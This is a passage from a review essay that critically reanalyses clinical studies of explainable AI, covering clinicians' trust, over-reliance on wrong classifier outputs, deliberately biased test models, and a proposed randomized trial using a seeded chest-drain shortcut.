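Trust rose by an average of 17.52% between the second and third phases (95% confidence interval 13.74% to 21.6%). The published averages imply a much smaller increase of about 3.5%, from about 6.7 to 6.95. The larger figure is probably the average of the percentage changes for individual images, which exaggerates increases. For example, if one rating doubles from 2 to 4 and another halves from 4 to 2, the changes of +100% and −50% average +25%, although average trust has not changed.

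Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so some of the rise may have come from familiarity with the AI or from seeing the images a third time. The researchers also treated 1,714 ratings as independent, although they came from 116 people, so the result looks more precise than it is.

Trust depended much more on agreement than on explanations. Across the second and third phases, participants gave an average trust rating of 7.55 when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. They also agreed with it slightly more often once they had explanations, in 79.5% of cases, up from 77.1%. This increase in agreement alone could account for about 0.07 of the 0.23-point rise in trust, given the 2.75-point gap between the two ratings. Participants' diagnostic accuracy did not improve significantly.

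The explanations also told participants whether the AI had found strong evidence or only some evidence. Participants should have trusted the uncertain predictions less, but their average trust was 6.95 for certain predictions and 6.96 for uncertain ones.

Chanda and colleagues then tested whether participants trusted the AI more when it gave the same reasons as they had given in the first phase. They measured the overlap between the two lists of features:

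overlap = 2 × shared features ÷ (clinician's features + AI's features)

If a dermatologist named three features, the AI named two, and one appeared in both lists, the overlap is (2 × 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.4. When both had diagnosed melanoma, trust rose weakly with overlap (a correlation of 0.23). For harmless moles, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.1. The AI's most common explanation for these was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that resembles melanoma. The AI had learned this label largely from one dermatologist who used it for most of the harmless moles in the training data, and many participants did not share that habit.

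Participants had written down their own reasons months before they saw the AI's, which makes this comparison more convincing.

### Willing to adopt, but not to change the diagnosis

In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten radiologists to stage lung cancer on whole-body scans by describing the tumour, the affected lymph nodes and any spread to other organs. For each of three patients, the radiologists chose a stage themselves, then saw an AI recommendation, and then saw one kind of explanation. They could revise their answer after each step. Afterwards, they rated how likely they would be to adopt the system compared with one that gave no explanations, on a five-point scale where 3 meant no difference.

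| Explanation | Form | Median rating | More willing | No difference | Less willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the scan that mattered | Heat map | 5.0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Concepts the model had learned | Feature plot | 4.5 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| The model's full decision logic | Decision tree | 4.0 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

All three results were statistically significant. If explanations made no difference and each radiologist was equally likely to prefer either option, the chance of all ten preferring the heat map would be about 1 in 1,000, or (½)¹⁰.

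The researchers also reported that all three kinds of explanation were significantly useful, but they tested only whether the ratings were above 1, the lowest score on the scale. A radiologist's rating of 2 counted as evidence of usefulness, so the result shows only that the radiologists did not find the explanations completely useless.

Only one radiologist changed a stage after seeing an explanation. This was not necessarily a failure, because the researchers had deliberately altered one recommendation for each participant, and a radiologist who had already staged that patient correctly had no reason to change her answer. But it shows that clinicians' willingness to adopt a system is a poor guide to whether its explanations will affect their decisions.

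No AI model produced the recommendations or the explanations, either. A consultant radiologist derived both from real radiology reports, so that a technically faulty explanation would not spoil the comparison between formats. This is a reasonable way to compare formats, but the explanations described a radiologist's reasoning, so nobody could check whether they were faithful to a model. The results suggest that radiologists would welcome explanations as sensible as a colleague's report. Real attribution maps often miss the finding they are supposed to explain, so they could well get lower ratings.

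The participants were not neutral either. The initials of all ten match those of the study's co-authors. They also knew they were comparing explanations, and they never used a system without explanations for more than one step at a time.

One of the feature plots showed that the supposed model relied on an oversimplified rule about distance from the main tumour. In the interviews, participants often blamed flaws like this on the explanation rather than the model. An explanation that reveals a model's flaws can therefore get a lower satisfaction rating than one that doesn't.

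### Looking for their own reasoning in the model

In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five psychologists use a working model. The psychologists screen patients for a Danish online clinic, and the model predicts which of four treatments a patient needs, such as treatment for depression or panic disorder. It combines the patient's answers into questionnaire scores like those the psychologists already use, then calculates the probability of each treatment from these scores and some background information. It repeats the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 5% of the network switched off. The display shows the spread of the results, and a wide spread means the model is uncertain. Users can also see which scores count for and against each treatment, and look up the individual answers.

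The psychologists judged each invented patient themselves and compared their reasoning with the model's. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it, or it agrees with me." Another thought the model reasoned like a screener but not like a clinician. They would let it send clear cases on to an interview, but not reject patients or make diagnoses, especially as it could not process what patients had written in their own words.

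The display sometimes showed the psychologists something they had missed. One patient had low scores on all the questionnaires they normally rely on, but the model recommended treatment for a specific phobia. The explanation pointed to a single answer in which the patient had reported having a phobia. One psychologist realised they should have checked the fear questionnaire. Here the psychologists could check the answer in the patient's record, which gave them a better reason to trust the model than its agreement with their own judgement.

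The psychologists' agreement with this model was weak evidence in its favour, because it had learned from treatment choices made by psychologists at the same clinic. If the team habitually overlooked something, the model could have learned the same omission, and the psychologists would still have agreed with it. Kelly and colleagues warn that early agreement may make clinicians rely on a model sooner and encourage confirmation bias. The psychologists had not seen any figures on the model's accuracy, and some said they would need them before using it.

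In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 heart specialists and other professionals about a model that predicts whether a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. They showed participants three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a short rule based on two blood values. Twelve liked the SHAP chart best. Ten said it matched their clinical experience, often because it gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of strain on the heart.

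Participants did not always like explanations that matched their own judgement. The short rule used blood values that they also considered important, but ten of them found it too simple or obvious, and one said, "I already knew that."

Nine participants also commented positively on what the SHAP chart conveyed about the prediction's accuracy. But SHAP values do not measure how often a model's predictions are right.

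Five of the 15 clinicians said that trust develops slowly and depends on continuous use. The Danish psychologists said similar things after trying the model on only a few patients. One trusted it more after using it for a while, and another said that disagreeing with one prediction did not reduce their trust. Both interview studies used single sessions of an hour or less, so they record what clinicians expect or feel at first, not how trust develops over months. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time to see whether their trust came to match a system's accuracy.

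Clinicians can learn from experience when to trust a model only if they find out which predictions were right. A cardiologist may learn within weeks whether a patient's heart failure got worse, but a gait specialist who accepts a wrong label may never find out. Her trust could keep growing because she and the classifier usually agree.

### What this means for interactive displays

Most of this evidence comes from static explanations. The dermatologists and heart specialists could not question the explanations they saw, and an interviewer controlled what the radiologists saw. In the 2026 review, 37 of the 51 studies used attributions, mostly heat maps laid over an image. The review excluded time-series data such as gait curves.

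The few studies of interactive displays do not show a consistent effect on trust. Kelly and colleagues let the Danish psychologists explore the display themselves but did not compare it with a static version. Neither the *EXMOS* dashboard study nor the later steering experiment found significant differences in trust, while the clinicians in the gaitXplorer study valued transparency but had doubts about the classifier. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which seven radiologists responded well to interactive explanations of prostate MRI. Ten other radiologists had distrusted attribution maps for the same kind of scan, but the interactive explanations used clinical concepts instead of heat maps, so the difference may have had nothing to do with interaction.

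Interaction could raise or lower a clinician's trust. A clinician who can open the underlying records may find a good reason to accept a surprising prediction, as the psychologists did with the phobia. She may also find a fault she would have missed with a static map, or look only at the views that support her first impression. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign clinicians to see the label alone, a static explanation or an interactive one, and record which views they opened.

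## Testing whether clinicians catch a wrong model

To find out what clinicians do when a classifier is wrong, researchers have to show them some wrong outputs and record whether the clinicians accept them. Trust questionnaires cannot measure this, and several well-known experiments on explanations used only correct advice.

### Two error rates

Researchers can describe a clinician's reliance on a classifier with two rates:

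over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance = correct outputs rejected ÷ all correct outputs

Average accuracy combines the effects of over-reliance and under-reliance, but under-reliance affects it more because most classifiers are usually right. In this invented example, clinicians judge whether each of 100 X-rays shows disease, with help from a classifier that classifies 80 correctly.

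| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 8 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 20% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 65% |
| Correct final diagnoses | 76 | 83 |

Trust and accuracy both rise, but the clinicians now catch only 7 of the 20 errors instead of 12. If the classifier is right in a share p of cases, and u and o are the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, then

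accuracy = p × (1 − u) + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

At a new hospital where the classifier is right only half the time, the same clinicians would get 70% of diagnoses right without explanations and 65% with them. In this example, explanations improve accuracy only if the classifier is right more than 62.5% of the time, which nobody could tell from the average at the first hospital.

A clinician who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake without the classifier. To measure how often the classifier misleads her, researchers can record her diagnosis before she sees the output and count how often she switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

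### Heat maps that pointed outside the lungs

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) deliberately built biased models to test whether explanations would expose the bias. In the experiment, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure. The AI scored each patient's likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older, and another overestimated heart failure in patients with obesity.

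Participants saw up to nine cases. Six had AI predictions, and three of those predictions were systematically biased, according to *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a note on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps on the chest X-ray.

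Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The other figures come from Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023).

| Model | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.5% |
| Biased | 61.7% | about 64% |

Heat maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost with the biased models. Chance could easily produce a difference of up to 3 points, even if every assessment were independent, so this may not be a real improvement.

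The heat maps could have warned clinicians, because they highlighted low bone density in the older patients and body fat in the heavier ones, neither of which was relevant to the diagnosis. In an example from Michigan Engineering, the highlighted features were outside the lungs of a patient without pneumonia, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

Average accuracy understates the harm done by the biased models. With heat maps, clinicians' accuracy rose by about 4.4 points when they used a standard model and fell by 9.1 when they used a biased one. A hospital that used both would still see its average accuracy rise if fewer than about a third of the predictions came from the biased model. The published accuracy also covers all three diagnoses, so it doesn't show how often clinicians accepted the diagnosis that the bias had distorted.

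The heat maps appeared only when the AI gave a diagnosis a score of 50 or more. A model that had learned to underestimate heart failure in women, for example, could have missed the disease without showing clinicians a heat map to question.

### Arrows, boxes and typical examples

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) tested only correct advice in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They asked 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays, each with written findings and a suggested diagnosis. Half of each physician's cases also had arrows pointing to the relevant area. A radiologist prepared all the advice, but some physicians believed that it came from an AI system, while others believed that it came from a radiologist.

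The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.12). Gaube and colleagues conclude that the non-radiologists benefited more, but they don't report testing whether the two effects differ.

The physicians gave their diagnosis by agreeing or disagreeing with the advice. All the advice was correct, so their accuracy was the share of advice they accepted, and the experiment measured only under-reliance. When the advice came with arrows and an AI label, under-reliance was about 13% among non-radiologists and 5% among radiologists. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, which its authors acknowledge.

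Gaube and colleagues suspect that their participants would have followed wrong advice too. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians often failed to reject inaccurate advice, and the two groups' accuracy with correct, unannotated advice did not differ significantly. Their guess is reasonable, but the arrows could have changed how physicians responded to errors.

Prinster and colleagues (2024) showed 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays each with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw local explanations, which were boxes around the regions that supposedly informed the advice. Others received global explanations, in which they saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own and were told that the AI worked by comparing images.

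When the advice was correct, physicians were right in 92.8% of cases with boxes and 85.3% with typical examples, but when it was wrong, these figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Six cases had correct advice and two had wrong advice, so average accuracy was 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical examples. A hospital that chose by average accuracy would pick the boxes, although they did not help physicians catch errors.

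When the advice was wrong, the difference between the two types of explanation was not significant. With roughly 220 readings with wrong advice for each type, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of several points in either direction. It also had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether boxes or examples increased over-reliance compared with advice alone.

Physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong. But the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt, so a questionnaire would not have detected the change in their behaviour.

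### Newer experiments and a real emergency department

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, covers 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, had no effect in six and worsened it in two. Some studies also found that clinicians' trust fell when the AI explained incorrect advice, which is what a useful explanation should achieve.

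In the 2026 imaging review by Ud Din and colleagues, only six of 51 studies explicitly measured safety, but the review describes several more careful experiments. In one, Jin and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw an attribution map. The last increase was not significant, and 31% of the changes that the maps prompted were wrong. If every change was from right to wrong or wrong to right, these figures imply fewer than 20 changes in 875 readings, so the maps seem to have had little effect of any kind.

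Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues collected 2,760 decisions from 92 radiologists who read mammograms. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect AI suggestions, with or without numerical information. Ud Din and colleagues left this experiment out of their main results because Rezazade Mehrizi's team had designed the explanations by hand. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about any particular attribution method, but it suggests that inaccuracy is not the only reason heat maps fail to reduce over-reliance.

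In a study by Bergomi and colleagues, ten clinicians complied with the AI 86% of the time. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues describe this in one place as compliance across all explanation formats and in another as compliance even on deliberately misclassified cases. The figure shows severe over-reliance if it is the rate for wrong predictions, but it could be consistent with good judgement if it covers all predictions and most were right.

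In the breast cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues, 28 clinicians saw explanations with different amounts of detail. The simplest version showed only the AI's confidence, the next added a map of the tumour's location, and the most detailed combined an enhanced map with confidence information. Clinicians found the detailed explanations harder to understand, and their diagnoses were less accurate than with the simplest version. This is good evidence against adding detail for its own sake, but less clear evidence of over-reliance, because accuracy also falls when confused clinicians reject correct predictions. Ud Din and colleagues do report that explanations in this study improved accuracy when the model was right and reduced it when the model was wrong, but they don't give separate rates for the two cases.

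Carlile and colleagues tested a system during routine emergency-department work. It analysed chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia and showed physicians its predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps. According to a review by Ud Din and colleagues, the 45 physicians did not change their diagnostic decisions, even though the model was highly accurate. Ignoring a system prevents over-reliance, but it also means physicians gain nothing when the system is right. The review doesn't separate correct from incorrect predictions, so we can't tell from it how often physicians accepted wrong predictions or rejected correct ones.

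Results may differ in other clinics. Ud Din and colleagues call this the only real-time prospective deployment in their review, but they rate three other studies as equally close to clinical practice. In one of them, Liu and colleagues found that clinicians at three centres became significantly better at grading narrowed neck arteries.

Studies that add a prediction and an explanation at the same time cannot separate their effects. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP values. Accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, and sensitivity (the share of actual positives that the physicians identified) rose from 72% to 87%, while specificity fell slightly. The predictions alone could have caused all of these changes.

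Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*. They asked 22 general practitioners to diagnose complex lung conditions with a conversational AI system, and varied how often its suggestions were wrong and whether it explained them with a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format changed how much participants trusted the AI but had no significant effect on accuracy, which was 97.5% with the more reliable system and 95.5% with the less reliable one.

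If the less reliable system was wrong in at least a fifth of cases, the participants must have corrected more than three quarters of its errors. They had up to 90 seconds to study each patient's records before seeing the AI's answer, and then chose from only three diagnoses, which may have made the errors unusually easy to catch. Every condition included an explanation, so the experiment does not show that the explanations helped.

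### Designs that interrupt acceptance

Both of the positive results for safety in the imaging review came from Cabitza and colleagues, who tested designs that made clinicians compare alternatives.

The "frictional" design gave 16 clinicians similar past cases to reason from, instead of an attribution map over a finished prediction. Accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, with a larger gain for specialists. The "judicial" design gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis. Compared with a single prediction, this improved accuracy and brought trust closer to the AI's actual performance.

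Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these designs work because clinicians have to weigh alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted region. Opposing arguments could have helped with a case like the older patient without pneumonia in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. An argument against pneumonia would have included the clear lungs, which a clinician using the heat map had to notice without help.

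The two studies were small, with at most 26 clinicians in total. The accuracy gains also do not prove that clinicians caught more of the model's errors, because accuracy would also rise if they rejected fewer correct predictions. A larger trial should report separately how often clinicians accept wrong predictions and how often they reject correct ones. It should also include weak arguments against correct predictions, because a clinician who is persuaded by every opposing argument would reject good advice.

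### Written reasoning instead of maps

Language models can explain their answers in words, and some can also use outside tools, such as a literature search or a clinical calculator. Systems that do this on their own initiative are called agentic AI. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing a model use tools affects how much physicians rely on it. The study compared OpenAI's o3 with tools, the same model without tools, and the older GPT-4o, which answered without showing any reasoning. Three physicians assessed the answers to 315 cases that combined text with medical images.

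The physicians preferred the reasoning of o3 with tools in 265 cases, most often because it cited literature or guidelines. Its final answer was correct in only 34.9% of cases, or about 110, so in at least 155 cases they preferred reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are much weaker than current ones, but clinicians using newer systems still have to recognise a well-written argument for a wrong conclusion.

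Yan and colleagues report over-reliance of 23.9% for o3 with tools and 27.4% without them, a difference so small that it could easily be due to chance. They also report that tools significantly reduced total reliance errors, from 104 to 54. Under-reliance accounted for 32 of the 50 fewer errors, with a rate of 4.6% with tools and 52.9% without.

These rates are also hard to compare with those from other experiments because they measure reliance by how the physicians ranked the three models' answers, not by their decisions about patients. Only the first-ranked answer counted as trusted. A wrong answer therefore counted as trusted whenever all three were wrong, and a correct answer ranked second counted as distrusted even if the first was also correct.

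*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that step-by-step reasoning resembles human thought and so encourages people to defer to the model, even though the steps may not reflect how it reached its answer. The paper recommends discouraging users from asking models for reasons. That recommendation goes further than the evidence, some of which the paper calls anecdotal. A cited guideline, unlike a heat map, at least gives a physician something to check outside the model. But she can catch an error this way only if she opens the guideline, and the paper cites a finding that fewer than 1% of people click through from Google's AI summaries to the sources.

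### Weak explanations or weak trials?

One interpretation of these results is that an explanation of a single case cannot reveal a faulty model. Many faults are patterns across patients. A high pneumonia score may be reasonable for one 82-year-old, so the bias becomes obvious only when every patient over 80 gets one. An attribution map also shows where a model found information but not which property it used. In the lung cancer staging study by Baskerville and colleagues, heat maps helped radiologists find errors about individual lesions but did not show the overall logic behind the stage.

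This cannot be the whole explanation, because the heat maps in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did reveal something wrong in individual cases. Anyone who knows that pneumonia affects the lungs could have questioned a map that highlighted areas outside them. Perhaps the clinicians did not look closely, or did not realise that a misplaced highlight was a reason to doubt the score. Jabbour said that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Ud Din and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

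The other interpretation is that the trials gave clinicians poor tools. Most of the explanations were fixed images, and participants had little training and no access to the model's training data. A clinician who doubted the pneumonia score could not check how the model had scored other patients over 80, or cover the highlighted region to see whether the score changed.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) cites some support for this view. Hoffman examined 34 explanation systems published between 2019 and 2021 and found that interactive adaptation contributed most to users' understanding but was the approach developers used least. However, users who understand a system may still miss its errors, and Afroogh and colleagues want experts to verify AI outputs in practice instead of relying on explanations produced after the fact.

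The audits of gait and COVID-19 classifiers provide better evidence. Attribution maps led the auditors to suspect faults, and follow-up experiments at least partly confirmed their suspicions. But a doctor with one patient doesn't have the auditors' many cases, plenty of time or reason to look for faults. The *EXMOS* experiments let healthcare workers explore training data but did not test whether the workers could catch wrong predictions.

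More features could also make things worse. Extra detail lowered accuracy in the breast cancer study, and a clinician with an interactive tool has more opportunities to find something that confirms a wrong label. The existing trials are fairly strong evidence that static heat maps do not protect against errors, but they provide almost no evidence about interactive tools, because none measured over-reliance with one.

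### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could separate these interpretations by seeding a shortcut, that is, deliberately training a classifier to rely on an irrelevant feature. Chest drains would work well, since Kina and Petersen have already trained networks to treat them as a sign of a collapsed lung. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should check that the attribution maps highlight the drain and that covering it changes the prediction. Otherwise, clinicians might miss the shortcut only because the map was wrong.

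The participants should be radiologists who had no part in building the system and do not know about the shortcut. The researchers would randomly assign them to one of three displays:

- **No explanation:** the classifier's label and confidence.
- **Static map:** the same information with a fixed heat map, including for negative predictions.
- **Full tool:** the map, similar training images, summaries of the training data, and a way to cover part of the image and recalculate the prediction.

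The summaries should include perhaps ten variables, such as age, sex, scanner and the presence of a drain. Showing only drains would give away the answer.

Everyone should train for the same length of time on their own display, with feedback on their mistakes and practice cases that involve a different shortcut. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* describes an experiment that varied both the tutorial and the explanation. A larger version of the trial proposed here could also vary both, to measure the effect of training separately.

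Each radiologist would then read the same 40 X-rays, ten of which the classifier had labelled wrongly. Five of the ten would show a drain but no collapsed lung, and the other five would show a collapsed lung but no drain. The radiologist would record a diagnosis, see the label and the assigned display, and record a final diagnosis. The researchers could calculate both error rates, count how often radiologists switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and measure the time each case took.

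After the last X-ray, the radiologists would say whether they thought the classifier had a systematic fault and, if so, what it was. They should also read a second set of X-rays with a classifier that does not rely on drains, with the two sets in random order. If the display made radiologists suspicious of every classifier, they would then report faults in the sound one too.

To detect a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 40%, researchers would need about 36 radiologists per display, or 108 in total. This assumes ten wrong labels per person, a correlation of 0.2 between one person's answers, 80% power, and an allowance for three comparisons between displays. Gaube and colleagues recruited 106 radiologists, although their experiment took only 10 to 15 minutes. Gait specialists are much scarcer, so a gait study would probably need several hospitals and more cases per person.

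| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Only the full tool reduces over-reliance | Static maps were a large part of the problem |
| Static maps and the full tool reduce it equally | Earlier participants may have lacked training, and the extra features add little |
| Neither reduces it, but users of the full tool identify the drain afterwards | Explanations help people audit a model but not judge a single case |
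| Neither reduces it, and few people identify the drain | Even training and access to the data are not enough |

A chest drain is easy to recognise, so clinicians who catch this shortcut might still miss one they cannot see. A second trial could introduce a slight difference in brightness between images from two scanners. A radiologist would be unlikely to notice the difference in one image but might find it by comparing the training data from each scanner.
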